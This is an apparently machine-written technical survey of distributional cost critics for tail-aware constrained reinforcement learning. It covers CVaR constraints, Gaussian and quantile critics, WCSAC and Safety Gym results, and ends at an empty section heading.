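# Distributional cost critics for tail-aware constrained reinforcement learning

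## Constraints on cost and what the average leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a distributional cost critic predicts the whole probability distribution of future cost, while an ordinary cost critic predicts only the average. At each time step, an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to undesirable behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and sets a limit on that cost. Most algorithms limit the average cost of an episode, one complete run of the task. But the average can stay within the limit even when a small share of episodes go far over it. Researchers built distributional critics to estimate and restrain that share.

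A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward and have a single number to maximise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons against this. First, a designer can't calculate the right penalty for a safety requirement before training, and a penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They added that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and a limit on cost expresses this directly.

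### The constrained decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function r, a nonnegative cost function c, a distribution over starting states, and a budget d. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected episode cost stays within the budget:

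$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Episodes can run to a thousand steps, and most algorithms shrink the weight of distant events with a discount factor γ, a number just below 1. The discounted cost-return from a state s and action a is

$$Z^c(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t), \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a$$

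With γ = 0.99, the usual choice, a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting lets the algorithm learn one function of state and action instead of a separate one for each time step.

It also creates a mismatch, because the designer states the budget for a whole undiscounted episode. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, convert the budget by assuming that cost accrues evenly over an episode of at most T steps:

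$$\bar d = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T}$$

This gives about 2.5 for d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is rough. Measured from the start of an episode, 25 violations have a discounted cost of about 22 if they occur in the first 25 steps, but about 0.001 if they occur in the last 25. They defend the assumption on the grounds that the algorithm applies the converted limit from every stored state-action pair, not only from the start of the episode.

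### How an algorithm enforces a limit on the mean

A critic is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that predicts a future total from the current state and action. An ordinary cost critic predicts the expected cost-return, $Q^c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z^c(s,a)]$. It learns from the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

$$Q^c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^c(s',a')\big]$$

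Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. The right-hand side uses the critic's own prediction for s′ and a′, so the algorithm can compute a training target from a single transition without waiting for the episode to end. It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap between the two sides.

Many algorithms store past transitions (state, action, reward, cost, next state) in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. Algorithms that can learn from old data in this way are called off-policy, while on-policy algorithms need fresh experience from the current policy at every update. The difference matters for safety because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a standard agent without a replay buffer has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

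Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used off-policy algorithm that trains an actor, the network that represents the policy, together with a reward critic. The actor receives a bonus for entropy, or randomness in its choices, so that it keeps exploring. An adjustable weight β sets the size of the bonus.

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier. The Lagrangian method, a general technique for constrained optimisation, replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one in which the excess over the budget carries a price λ, the multiplier:

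$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected reward and expected cost of the policy. In SAC-Lagrangian the actor minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log \pi(a\mid s) - Q^r(s,a) + \lambda\, Q^c(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q^r$ is the reward critic's prediction, and the multiplier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,(d - Q^c(s,a))\big]$$

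with the converted budget in the place of d. The second expression pushes λ up when predicted cost exceeds the budget and lets it sink when there is room to spare. Training alternates between the two halves of the job. The agent acts for a while and stores what happened; the algorithm then draws a batch from the buffer and updates the critics, the actor, β and λ in turn. The speed of the multiplier needs care. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, report that a high learning rate for λ makes training oscillate and a low one slows it down.

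This loop uses only the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same violation, even if their costs are spread differently across episodes, so the multiplier responds to both in the same way.

Four other mean-cost methods, all on-policy, are standard baselines. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) solves a small constrained problem at each update inside a trust region, which limits how far the update may move the policy. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO, which also uses a trust region. PPO-Lagrangian does the same for PPO, which restrains its updates by simpler means. FOCOPS solves the constrained trust-region problem over policies in general, then projects the solution onto the policies its network can represent. Even the mean cost is not always easy to control.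 In theory, CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, but Ray and colleagues found that it exceeded the cost limit on virtually all of their tasks, which they attributed to approximation errors. The Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more or less reliably.

### The distribution behind the average

The Bellman equation for the mean has a counterpart for the whole distribution:

$$Z^c(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma\, Z^c(S',A')$$

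The D over the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". The cost-return from the current state and action has the same distribution as the immediate cost plus the discounted cost-return from the next state and action, which are capitalized because they are random. Suppose the current step costs 1, and the cost-return from the next step onward is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the cost-return from the current step is 1 + 99 = 100 with probability 0.1, and 1 with probability 0.9. The mean equation correctly gives 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, but infinitely many other distributions have the same mean.

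*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) brought this equation into soft actor-critic to learn cost. A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so every such critic needs a compact description of one, such as a mean and variance for a Gaussian critic or a set of quantiles for a quantile critic.

### Measuring the tail

Once a distribution is available, the designer has to choose which feature of it to limit. Let $F_C^{-1}(u)$ be the u-quantile of the cost C, the smallest value that at least a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed, and let the risk level α be the fraction of worst outcomes that counts as the tail. Value at risk (VaR) is the point where the tail begins:

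$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

When α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the mean. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming run a trained policy for 100 episodes and average the ten highest episode costs. They call the policy tail-safe if this average is within the budget. CVaR is one of the distortion risk measures, which differ in how they weight the quantiles.

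The meaning of α varies between papers. Here, α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. In some papers, α is instead the confidence level, which is 1 − α here, so their "CVaR at 0.95" averages the worst 5% of outcomes. Checking which end of the scale gives the mean shows which convention a paper uses. Here α = 1 gives the mean, so the agent labeled WCSAC-0.9 is almost indifferent to risk and WCSAC-0.1 is cautious.

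The other source of error is a second formula for CVaR, the expected cost given that cost is at least VaR, which Yang and colleagues use in their definition. It agrees with the integral when cost varies continuously, but can be badly wrong when many episodes have exactly the same cost. This matters because episodes with a cost of exactly 0 are common.

Two invented policies illustrate the differences. Policy A, an example from Tetteh and Fleming, has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, and Policy B has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes. Both have zero cost in all other episodes, so each has a mean cost of 10, which is within a budget of 25.

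| Risk level α | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

Policies A and B have the same CVaR at every α from 1 down to 0.1. A constraint on CVaR at α = 0.1 rejects both, which is an improvement on the mean, but only a smaller α separates them. VaR does worse at α = 0.1 because it is 0 for both policies, since 90% of A's episodes and 99% of B's cost nothing. The conditional formula for CVaR, which averages the costs at or above VaR, also fails here. Every episode costs at least 0, so the formula averages all of them and returns the mean, 10, while the integral formula gives 100.

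Because cost is never negative, the mean still limits the tail. The worst fraction α of episodes can account for at most all of the cost, so CVaR at level α is at most the mean divided by α. With a mean of 25 and α = 0.1, CVaR can be as high as 250, ten times the budget. Policies A and B, which have a mean of 10, both reach their bound of 100. The same inequality gives a crude way to control the tail without a distributional critic. Keeping the mean at or below αd, here 2.5, ensures that CVaR at level 0.1 does not exceed 25. However, this also rules out harmless policies, such as one that costs exactly 20 in every episode.

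How often episodes exceed the budget doesn't show how far they exceed it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an agent may move or stay at each of two steps, and each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on mean cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step meets this limit, with a mean cost of 1.8, but 81% of its episodes cost 2 and exceed the limit by 0.05. Policy B exceeds a budget of 25 in just 1% of episodes, but by 975. CVaR is appealing as a constraint largely because it depends on both the size of the excess and its frequency.

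### The benchmark tasks

Most experiments in this field use two related suites of simulated robot tasks. The older is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Its robot is a Point (which turns and moves in a plane), a Car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged Doggo. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level. Level 1 has some dangerous elements and level 2 has many. The layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

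Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended the suite as Safety-Gymnasium. It includes velocity-limited locomotion tasks as well as navigation. In the locomotion tasks, simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost of 1 at each step where their speed exceeds a threshold.

Both suites build their costs from binary signals, which are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym's benchmarks cap the cost at 1 per step, even if there are several violations. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, according to Tetteh and Fleming, the step cost is the sum of separate binary signals, so it can exceed 1. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the usual budget is 25, or violations on 2.5% of steps. In Policy B's bad episode, which has a cost of 1,000, the robot would be in violation at every step.

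Reward and cost conflict more in the velocity tasks than in the navigation tasks. When Ji and colleagues trained PPO without any constraint, its mean episode cost was 933 on HalfCheetah and 944 on Ant, so it was exceeding the speed limit almost all the time. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, its mean cost was 48. Constraining the mean cost does reduce it substantially. Across the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

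Researchers also customarily report means on these benchmarks. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring average episode reward, average episode cost, and cost per step over all of training. None of these measures shows how cost varies from one episode to the next.

One early experiment shows how a mean can hide a tail of high-cost episodes. Yang and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian on their own Safety Gym navigation task, with fixed hazards, a fixed goal and a mean-cost limit of 15. They then ran the final policies from three training runs for 100 episodes each. The mean cost over all 300 episodes was 14.3, within the limit, but the 30 worst episodes averaged 141.8. Those 30 therefore account for about 99% of the total cost, and the other 270 averaged roughly 0.13 each, a distribution very close to policy A's. Three training runs are few, and the pooled figures don't show whether all three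 had such a tail or a single bad run produced most of it.

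## Gaussian cost critics

A Gaussian cost critic predicts the mean and variance of the cost-return for each state and action. It treats the cost-return as normally distributed, so a short formula gives the average of its tail. WCSAC, a 2021 algorithm by Yang and colleagues, is built around such a critic, but most of its design came from an earlier method that had no cost signal.

### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

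Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained simulated cars to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. The agent controlled only its acceleration. Other drivers might yield, ignore the car or speed up, so the same action in the same observed state could end in success or a crash. A crash gave a reward of −50, and completing the manoeuvre gave a positive reward that shrank with time. Tang and colleagues had first tried much larger crash penalties, such as −1,000, but the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

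Instead, they trained a critic to predict the mean and variance of future reward, and a policy to maximise the CVaR of reward, which here is the average of the lowest α fraction of outcomes. The method had no separate cost or constraint. They built it on DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. They also gave the networks α as an extra input, drawn at random for each training episode, so that a user could choose the level of caution after training.

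Tang and colleagues tested the policies in faster and denser traffic than in training, with 100 trials per condition. In the left-turn task, the policies with α at 0.3 or below never crashed, while DDPG crashed in 6–20% of trials. In the merge task, the policy with α = 0.1 crashed in at most 1% of trials, but it completed only 5–11% of its merges, compared with all of them in training traffic. DDPG completed at least 95% and crashed in 1–5%. Much of the safety at low α in the merge task therefore came from not merging. Comparisons between high and low α also need some care, because at α = 1 the method crashed in 15% of left turns in training traffic and DDPG in none, even though the two should pursue the same objective.

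Yang and colleagues applied the critic to cost. They used the upper tail instead of the lower one, made CVaR a constraint instead of the objective, replaced DDPG with soft actor-critic, and trained a separate agent for each α.

### The variance recursion

The critic learns the mean from the ordinary Bellman equation. The variance needs an equation of its own, which comes from squaring the distributional one. Write Z for the cost-return from the current state and action, Z′ for the cost-return from the next state and action, and c for the immediate cost. Since Z has the same distribution as c + γZ′,

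$$\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Z'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z'^2]$$

The variance V^c is the expected square minus the squared mean. Rearranged, this means that the expected square from any given next state and action is V^c + (Q^c)². Substituting that for the last term and subtracting the current squared mean gives

$$V^c(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q^c(S',A')] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^c(S',A') + Q^c(S',A')^2\big] - Q^c(s,a)^2$$

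This is the form in both papers. If the mean satisfies its own Bellman equation exactly, the immediate cost cancels and the recursion becomes easier to read:

$$V^c(s,a) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^c(S',A')\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[Q^c(S',A')\big]\Big)$$

The variance of the cost-return is the expected variance after the next step plus the variance from not knowing where that step will lead, both multiplied by the squared discount factor. In the earlier example, the current step costs 1 and the rest costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The rest has a variance of 900, so the cost-return has a variance of 0.9801 × 900 ≈ 882, or a standard deviation of 29.7.

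The recursion is exact for any cost-return with finite variance. Only the training loss and the tail formula assume a normal distribution.

Later algorithms kept the Gaussian approximation. *TRC* (2023), a trust-region method, learns the expected squared cost directly, then subtracts the squared mean to get the variance. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that expected cost can fail to ensure safety when the distribution has several peaks or a heavy tail, but it uses a Gaussian approximation for illustration.

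### The training loss

To train the critic, Yang and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues before them, measure how far the predicted distribution is from its target with the 2-Wasserstein distance. In one dimension, the square of this distance is the average squared gap between the two distributions' quantiles. The u-quantile of a normal distribution is μ + σΦ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so

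$$W_2^2 = \int_0^1 \big[(\mu_1-\mu_2) + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)\,\Phi^{-1}(u)\big]^2 du = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because Φ⁻¹(u) averages to 0 over all u, and the last term keeps its coefficient because Φ⁻¹(u)² averages to 1. Both papers give the general matrix version, in which the variance part is the trace of V₁ + V₂ − 2(V₂^{1/2}V₁V₂^{1/2})^{1/2}. For scalars, this is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂ = (σ₁ − σ₂)², so the variance network learns by matching standard deviations.

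That can bias the variance estimate when the targets are noisy. The recursion contains an expectation over next states, but each transition in the replay buffer records only one. In the example, suppose the next state reveals whether the cost of 100 is coming. With the correct mean of 10.9, the sampled variance target is 100² − 10.9² ≈ 9,881 in a tenth of transitions and 1 − 10.9² ≈ −118 in the rest. These average to the correct 882. But the negative targets have no real square root, so an implementation has to replace them with zero or a value close to it. The loss then pulls the predicted standard deviation towards the average of the square roots, which is about 9.9, a third of the true value. The example is extreme because a single step settles the whole outcome, but the bias is always downward when the targets vary and none is negative, since the average of square roots is never more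 than the square root of the average. Underestimating the variance in this way makes the tail look shorter than it is.

### Reading CVaR from a mean and a variance

A normally distributed cost is μ + σX, where X is standard normal, so its CVaR is μ plus σ times the average of X over its highest α fraction. That average is φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α, where φ is the standard normal density. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q^c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V^c(s,a)}$$

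The standard deviation is multiplied by 0 at α = 1, 0.195 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. WCSAC uses this estimate where SAC-Lagrangian uses the mean cost, and the two are equal at α = 1. Yang and colleagues also used separate networks for the mean and the variance, partly so that removing the variance network from WCSAC would give SAC-Lagrangian.

Tang and colleagues print the factor differently, as φ(α)/Φ(α). Taken literally, this is 0.735 at α = 0.1, less than half the correct value, and 0.288 at α = 1, where it should be 0. The later form is the correct one for reimplementing the 2019 method.

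A closed form makes CVaR fast to compute. The algorithm needs a CVaR for every state-action pair in every batch, and estimating each one by simulating many episodes would be far too slow.

### When costs are not normal

Policies A and B from the previous section show how large the formula's error can be. The table adds a less extreme case, an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and decreases steadily from there. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives its CVaR as the mean times (1 − ln α), or 3.30 times the mean at α = 0.1. The last column gives a bound that holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance.

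| Cost distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | True CVaR at α = 0.1 | Normal formula | Bound for any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (100 in 10% of episodes) | 10 | 30 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Policy B (1,000 in 1% of episodes) | 10 | 99.5 | 100 | 185 | 308 |
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 33 | 28 | 40 |

For policy A, the formula's result is too low by more than a third. All of A's spread comes from a few high costs, but a normal curve puts as much spread below the mean as above it. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, it puts 37% of its probability on negative costs, which cannot occur. The result for policy B is too high. One episode in a hundred raises the standard deviation to nearly 100, and the formula applies that spread to the whole worst tenth of episodes, although nine-tenths of them have zero cost.

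Suppose a policy incurs a fixed cost in an episode with probability p and no cost otherwise. At α = 0.1, the normal formula underestimates CVaR when p is between about 3.7% and 24.5%, and overestimates it outside that range. With a budget of 25, a policy that costs 39 in 10% of its episodes would meet the budget under the formula, although its true CVaR is 39. A policy that costs 140 in 1% of its episodes would exceed the budget under the formula, although its true CVaR is 14.

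The direction of the error also depends on α. For policy B at α = 0.01, the formula gives 275, but the true value is 1,000. Yang and colleagues warn in their later paper that the Gaussian approximation may underestimate the tail, and they built a game with a two-peaked cost distribution in which it did. Policy B shows that the approximation can also overestimate the tail at another α, which reduces reward rather than safety.

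Tang and colleagues gave two reasons for accepting the normal approximation. The loss from a crash is bounded, so they thought a normal distribution's light tail was not too restrictive. The approximation also applies to each state-action pair separately, so the distribution for a state across all available actions can still have several peaks.

The first argument seems weak to me as a defence for costs, since policies A and B are bounded as well.

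The second helps only where the choice of action decides the outcome. In the driving tasks, the other driver's behaviour often decided it, so the same action could lead to either a crash or a clean turn. The predicted standard deviation was still informative there, rising as the car crossed the path of an oncoming vehicle and falling once it had cleared the junction. A Gaussian critic can thus rank situations by risk fairly well and still be wrong about the size of the tail, which matters for a constraint with a numerical budget.

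### A bound that needs no shape

The mean and variance do limit CVaR without any assumption of normality:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives this inequality with α as the confidence level, so the fraction under the root is inverted there. To prove the inequality, let W equal 1/α on the worst α fraction of outcomes and 0 on the others. W has mean 1, and CVaR is the mean of WC, so the gap between CVaR and the mean of C is the covariance of W and C. This covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of W is √((1 − α)/α).

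At α = 0.1 the factor is 3, compared with 1.755 under normality. The bound is exact when cost takes two values and the higher one occurs with probability α. This is true of Policy A at α = 0.1, where the bound is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, and of Policy B at α = 0.01, where the bound equals the true CVaR of 1,000.

The shape of a policy's cost distribution could never make a constraint built on this bound accept an unsafe policy, but the constraint would reject many safe ones. Suppose costs are normal with a mean of 10, the budget is 25, and α = 0.1. The normal formula correctly allows a standard deviation of up to 8.5, while the bound allows only 5, so the agent would have to give up reward to remove harmless variation. For policy B at the same α, the bound is 308, more than three times the true value. Even the cruder limit from the previous section, the mean divided by α, is tighter at 100. The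 variance-based bound improves on that limit only when the standard deviation is less than √((1 − α)/α) times the mean, or three times the mean at α = 0.1.

Constraining VaR instead of CVaR would not relax the bound. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, reports that when only the mean and variance are known, the highest possible VaR equals the highest possible CVaR. In the worst case, every outcome in the tail has the same cost, so the cost at which the tail begins is also the tail's average.

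*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee et al., 2021), which studies investment portfolios, shows that structural knowledge about a distribution, such as symmetry or a single peak, changes only the coefficient on the standard deviation in the worst-case risk. A designer who knew something about the shape of the cost distribution could therefore choose a factor between 1.755 and 3. The paper also warns that the worst case over all shapes is not a safe estimate when the mean and variance are themselves estimated from data. This warning is especially relevant to a critic, because its mean and variance are both network predictions.

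### The StaticEnv experiment

Yang and colleagues first tested WCSAC in 2021 on StaticEnv, the navigation task in which SAC-Lagrangian had produced a long tail of costs. The robot started each episode at a random position and received a penalty of 0.2 per step to encourage speed. They set a cost budget of 15 and trained each agent for three million steps. The table pools 300 test episodes from three training runs per agent. The last column, the share of total cost that fell in the worst 30 episodes, is calculated from the other figures.

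| Agent | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Return | Share of cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no constraint) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 | 26% |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 | 36% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 | 99% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 | 75% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 | 99% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 | about 100% |

Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 brought the worst tenth within the budget. Its return was 0.7 lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, a modest loss on a task where a random policy scored −20.1. In the recorded paths, this agent kept well away from the hazards and so took longer routes, which may explain the lower return.

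SAC-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than unconstrained SAC, but its cost in the worst tenth of cases was two and a half times that of SAC. A single bad training run could explain the worse tail. Chance may also explain part of the large gap between SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC at α = 0.9, which have nearly the same constraint.

WCSAC at α = 0.1, like SAC-Lagrangian, had nearly all its cost in its worst tenth of episodes, so its episode costs were far from normally distributed. If the 30 worst episodes had all cost the same, applying the CVaR formula for a normal distribution to the episode costs would give about 89 for SAC-Lagrangian and 9 for WCSAC, well below the measured 141.8 and 14.3. The critic predicts discounted cost from each state and action, not the cost of a whole episode, so a measured CVaR just under the budget is not evidence that its tail estimates were accurate.

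The same concentration of cost makes the result hard to attribute to the variance. When all the cost lies in the worst tenth, CVaR at α = 0.1 is ten times the mean, so keeping CVaR below 15 means keeping the mean below 1.5. WCSAC ended with a mean cost of 1.4. A mean-cost method with its budget cut from 15 to 1.5 would have had the same target, but the experiment did not include one.

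## Quantile cost critics

A quantile cost critic predicts the costs below which given fractions of outcomes fall, and does not require the distribution to have a particular shape. Ten quantiles are enough to represent policy A's cost distribution exactly, as nine zeros and one 100. The critic learns these values by quantile regression, a method long used in economics.

### A loss with its minimum at a quantile

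Training with squared error moves a prediction towards the mean. Quantile regression instead charges different prices for predicting too low and too high. For a level τ between 0 and 1, and an error u equal to the observed cost minus the prediction, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is 1 too low costs 0.9, and one that is 1 too high costs 0.1.

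Suppose a policy's cost is 0, 1, 2, 10 or 100, all equally likely, and τ = 0.7. For each unit of increase, raising the prediction reduces the loss by 0.7 for every outcome above it and adds 0.3 for every outcome below. Between 2 and 10, two outcomes lie above the prediction and three below, so raising it reduces the loss by 1.4 and adds 0.9. Between 10 and 100, one lies above and four below, so raising it reduces the loss by 0.7 and adds 1.2. The loss is therefore lowest at 10. This is the 0.7-quantile, because four of the five outcomes are at most 10 but only three are at most 2. For a continuous distribution, the reductions and additions balance exactly where a fraction τ of outcomes lies below the prediction. Changing the 100 to 1,000 would leave the quantile at 10, since only the number of outcomes on each side matters.

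*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to learn the distribution of future reward. It showed that minimising the Wasserstein distance to sampled outcomes can lead to the wrong distribution, while the gradient of the quantile loss is unbiased even from single samples. The paper's text swaps the two weights in the loss, but its formula is correct.

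In the earlier example, the cost-return is 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1. At level 0.95, a prediction between these values moves up by 0.95 of a step in a tenth of transitions and down by 0.05 of a step in the rest, so it rises by 0.05 of a step on average until it reaches 100. At level 0.85, it falls by the same average amount until it reaches 1. Quantile regression thus recovers both values using one next state at a time, without the downward bias of the Gaussian critic's loss.

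### One critic update

Let $q_\tau(s,a)$ be the critic's prediction of the τ-quantile of the cost-return. For a stored transition, the critic's own predictions at the next state serve as samples of the future cost. The algorithm compares every current prediction, at levels τ₁ to τ_N, with every next-state prediction, at levels τ′₁ to τ′_N′:

$$\delta_{ij} = c + \gamma\, q_{\tau'_j}(s',a') - q_{\tau_i}(s,a)$$

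Comparing a state's quantiles only with next-state quantiles at the same level would be a mistake. A state's 0.95-quantile may be high because there is a one-in-ten chance that the next state is dangerous, even if the cost from each next state is certain.

The plain quantile loss has the same slope however small the error is. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks, so they also tried a version that is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ. This is the quantile Huber loss:

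$$\rho^\kappa_\tau(\delta) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}_{\{\delta<0\}}\big|\,\frac{L_\kappa(\delta)}{\kappa}, \qquad L_\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta|\le\kappa \\ \kappa\big(|\delta|-\tfrac12\kappa\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The indicator equals 1 when the prediction is above the target and 0 otherwise. On 57 Atari games, the change modestly raised the agent's median score, from 199% to 211% of the human score.

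In the quantile form of WCSAC, one critic update has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the replay buffer.
2. For each transition, sample an action a′ from the current policy at the next state.
3. Draw N levels for the current state and N′ levels for the next state, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the next-state quantiles with a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic. Discount them and add the immediate cost.
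5. Subtract the current predictions to get N × N′ errors, and apply the quantile Huber loss to each.
6. Sum over the current levels, average over the next-state levels, and take a gradient step. Then move the target network slightly towards the critic.

Suppose the immediate cost is 1, γ = 0.99, and the two sampled next-state quantiles are 0 and 100, so the targets are 1 and 100. The current predictions are 5 at level 0.25 and 40 at level 0.75. Each prediction has one target above it and one below. The lower prediction gets an upward push of 0.25 and a downward push of 0.75, so it falls. The weights are reversed for the higher prediction, so it rises.

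### Fixed, sampled and learned levels

The 2017 algorithm, QR-DQN, has one network output for each of N fixed quantile levels, which are the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 1. With ten outputs, the levels are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Of all sets of N equally weighted values, the quantiles at these midpoints have the smallest average gap from the true quantile function. Dabney and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed policy, repeating the exact version of the update converges to a single set of quantiles.

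An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level τ as an input, so one network can estimate the quantile at any level. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) turn τ into 64 cosine features, pass them through a learned layer, and multiply the result element by element with the network's state features. The network's accuracy depends on its size and training rather than on a fixed number of outputs. On six Atari games, sampling eight levels for the prediction and eight for the target gave most of the long-term benefit of using more samples. The paper left open whether the convergence proof for fixed levels extends to IQN.

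A third method, FQF, trains a second network to propose quantile levels for each state and action. In theory, this approximates the distribution better, but Yang and colleagues chose IQN for WCSAC because it had done better in earlier experiments and has fewer settings to tune.

Later cost critics use either fixed or sampled quantile levels. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use IQN, which samples the levels, and the second paper sorts them after sampling. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses fixed levels.

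### Reading CVaR from the quantiles

When the quantile levels are fixed, the algorithm estimates CVaR by averaging the predictions at levels above 1 − α. At α = 0.5, for example, it averages the top 16 of 32 quantiles. Li and colleagues' printed formula divides the sum of these predictions by the total number of quantiles, which roughly halves the estimate at their settings. A reimplementation should divide by the number in the tail instead.

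With IQN, the algorithm draws K levels uniformly from the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{\tilde\tau_k}(s,a), \qquad \tilde\tau_k \sim U[1-\alpha,\,1]$$

Yang and colleagues use quantile levels from the tail alone to estimate CVaR, but they train the critic on levels from the whole range because the targets depend on the whole distribution. At α = 0.1, only about a tenth of the training levels therefore fall in the tail. Ten fixed levels would miss policy B's one-in-a-hundred cost.

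Keswani and colleagues bound the error in CVaR by δ/√α, where δ is the root mean square error of the predicted quantiles over all levels. In the worst case, the whole error lies in the tail. The bound is 1.4δ at α = 0.5, 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and 10δ at α = 0.01. Subtracting the bound from the budget would guarantee safety, but computing δ requires the true distribution. They left the budget unchanged, arguing that the training loss quickly became small. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because the loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions. If the predictions are too low everywhere, the targets are too low as well.

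### The bias from the Huber loss

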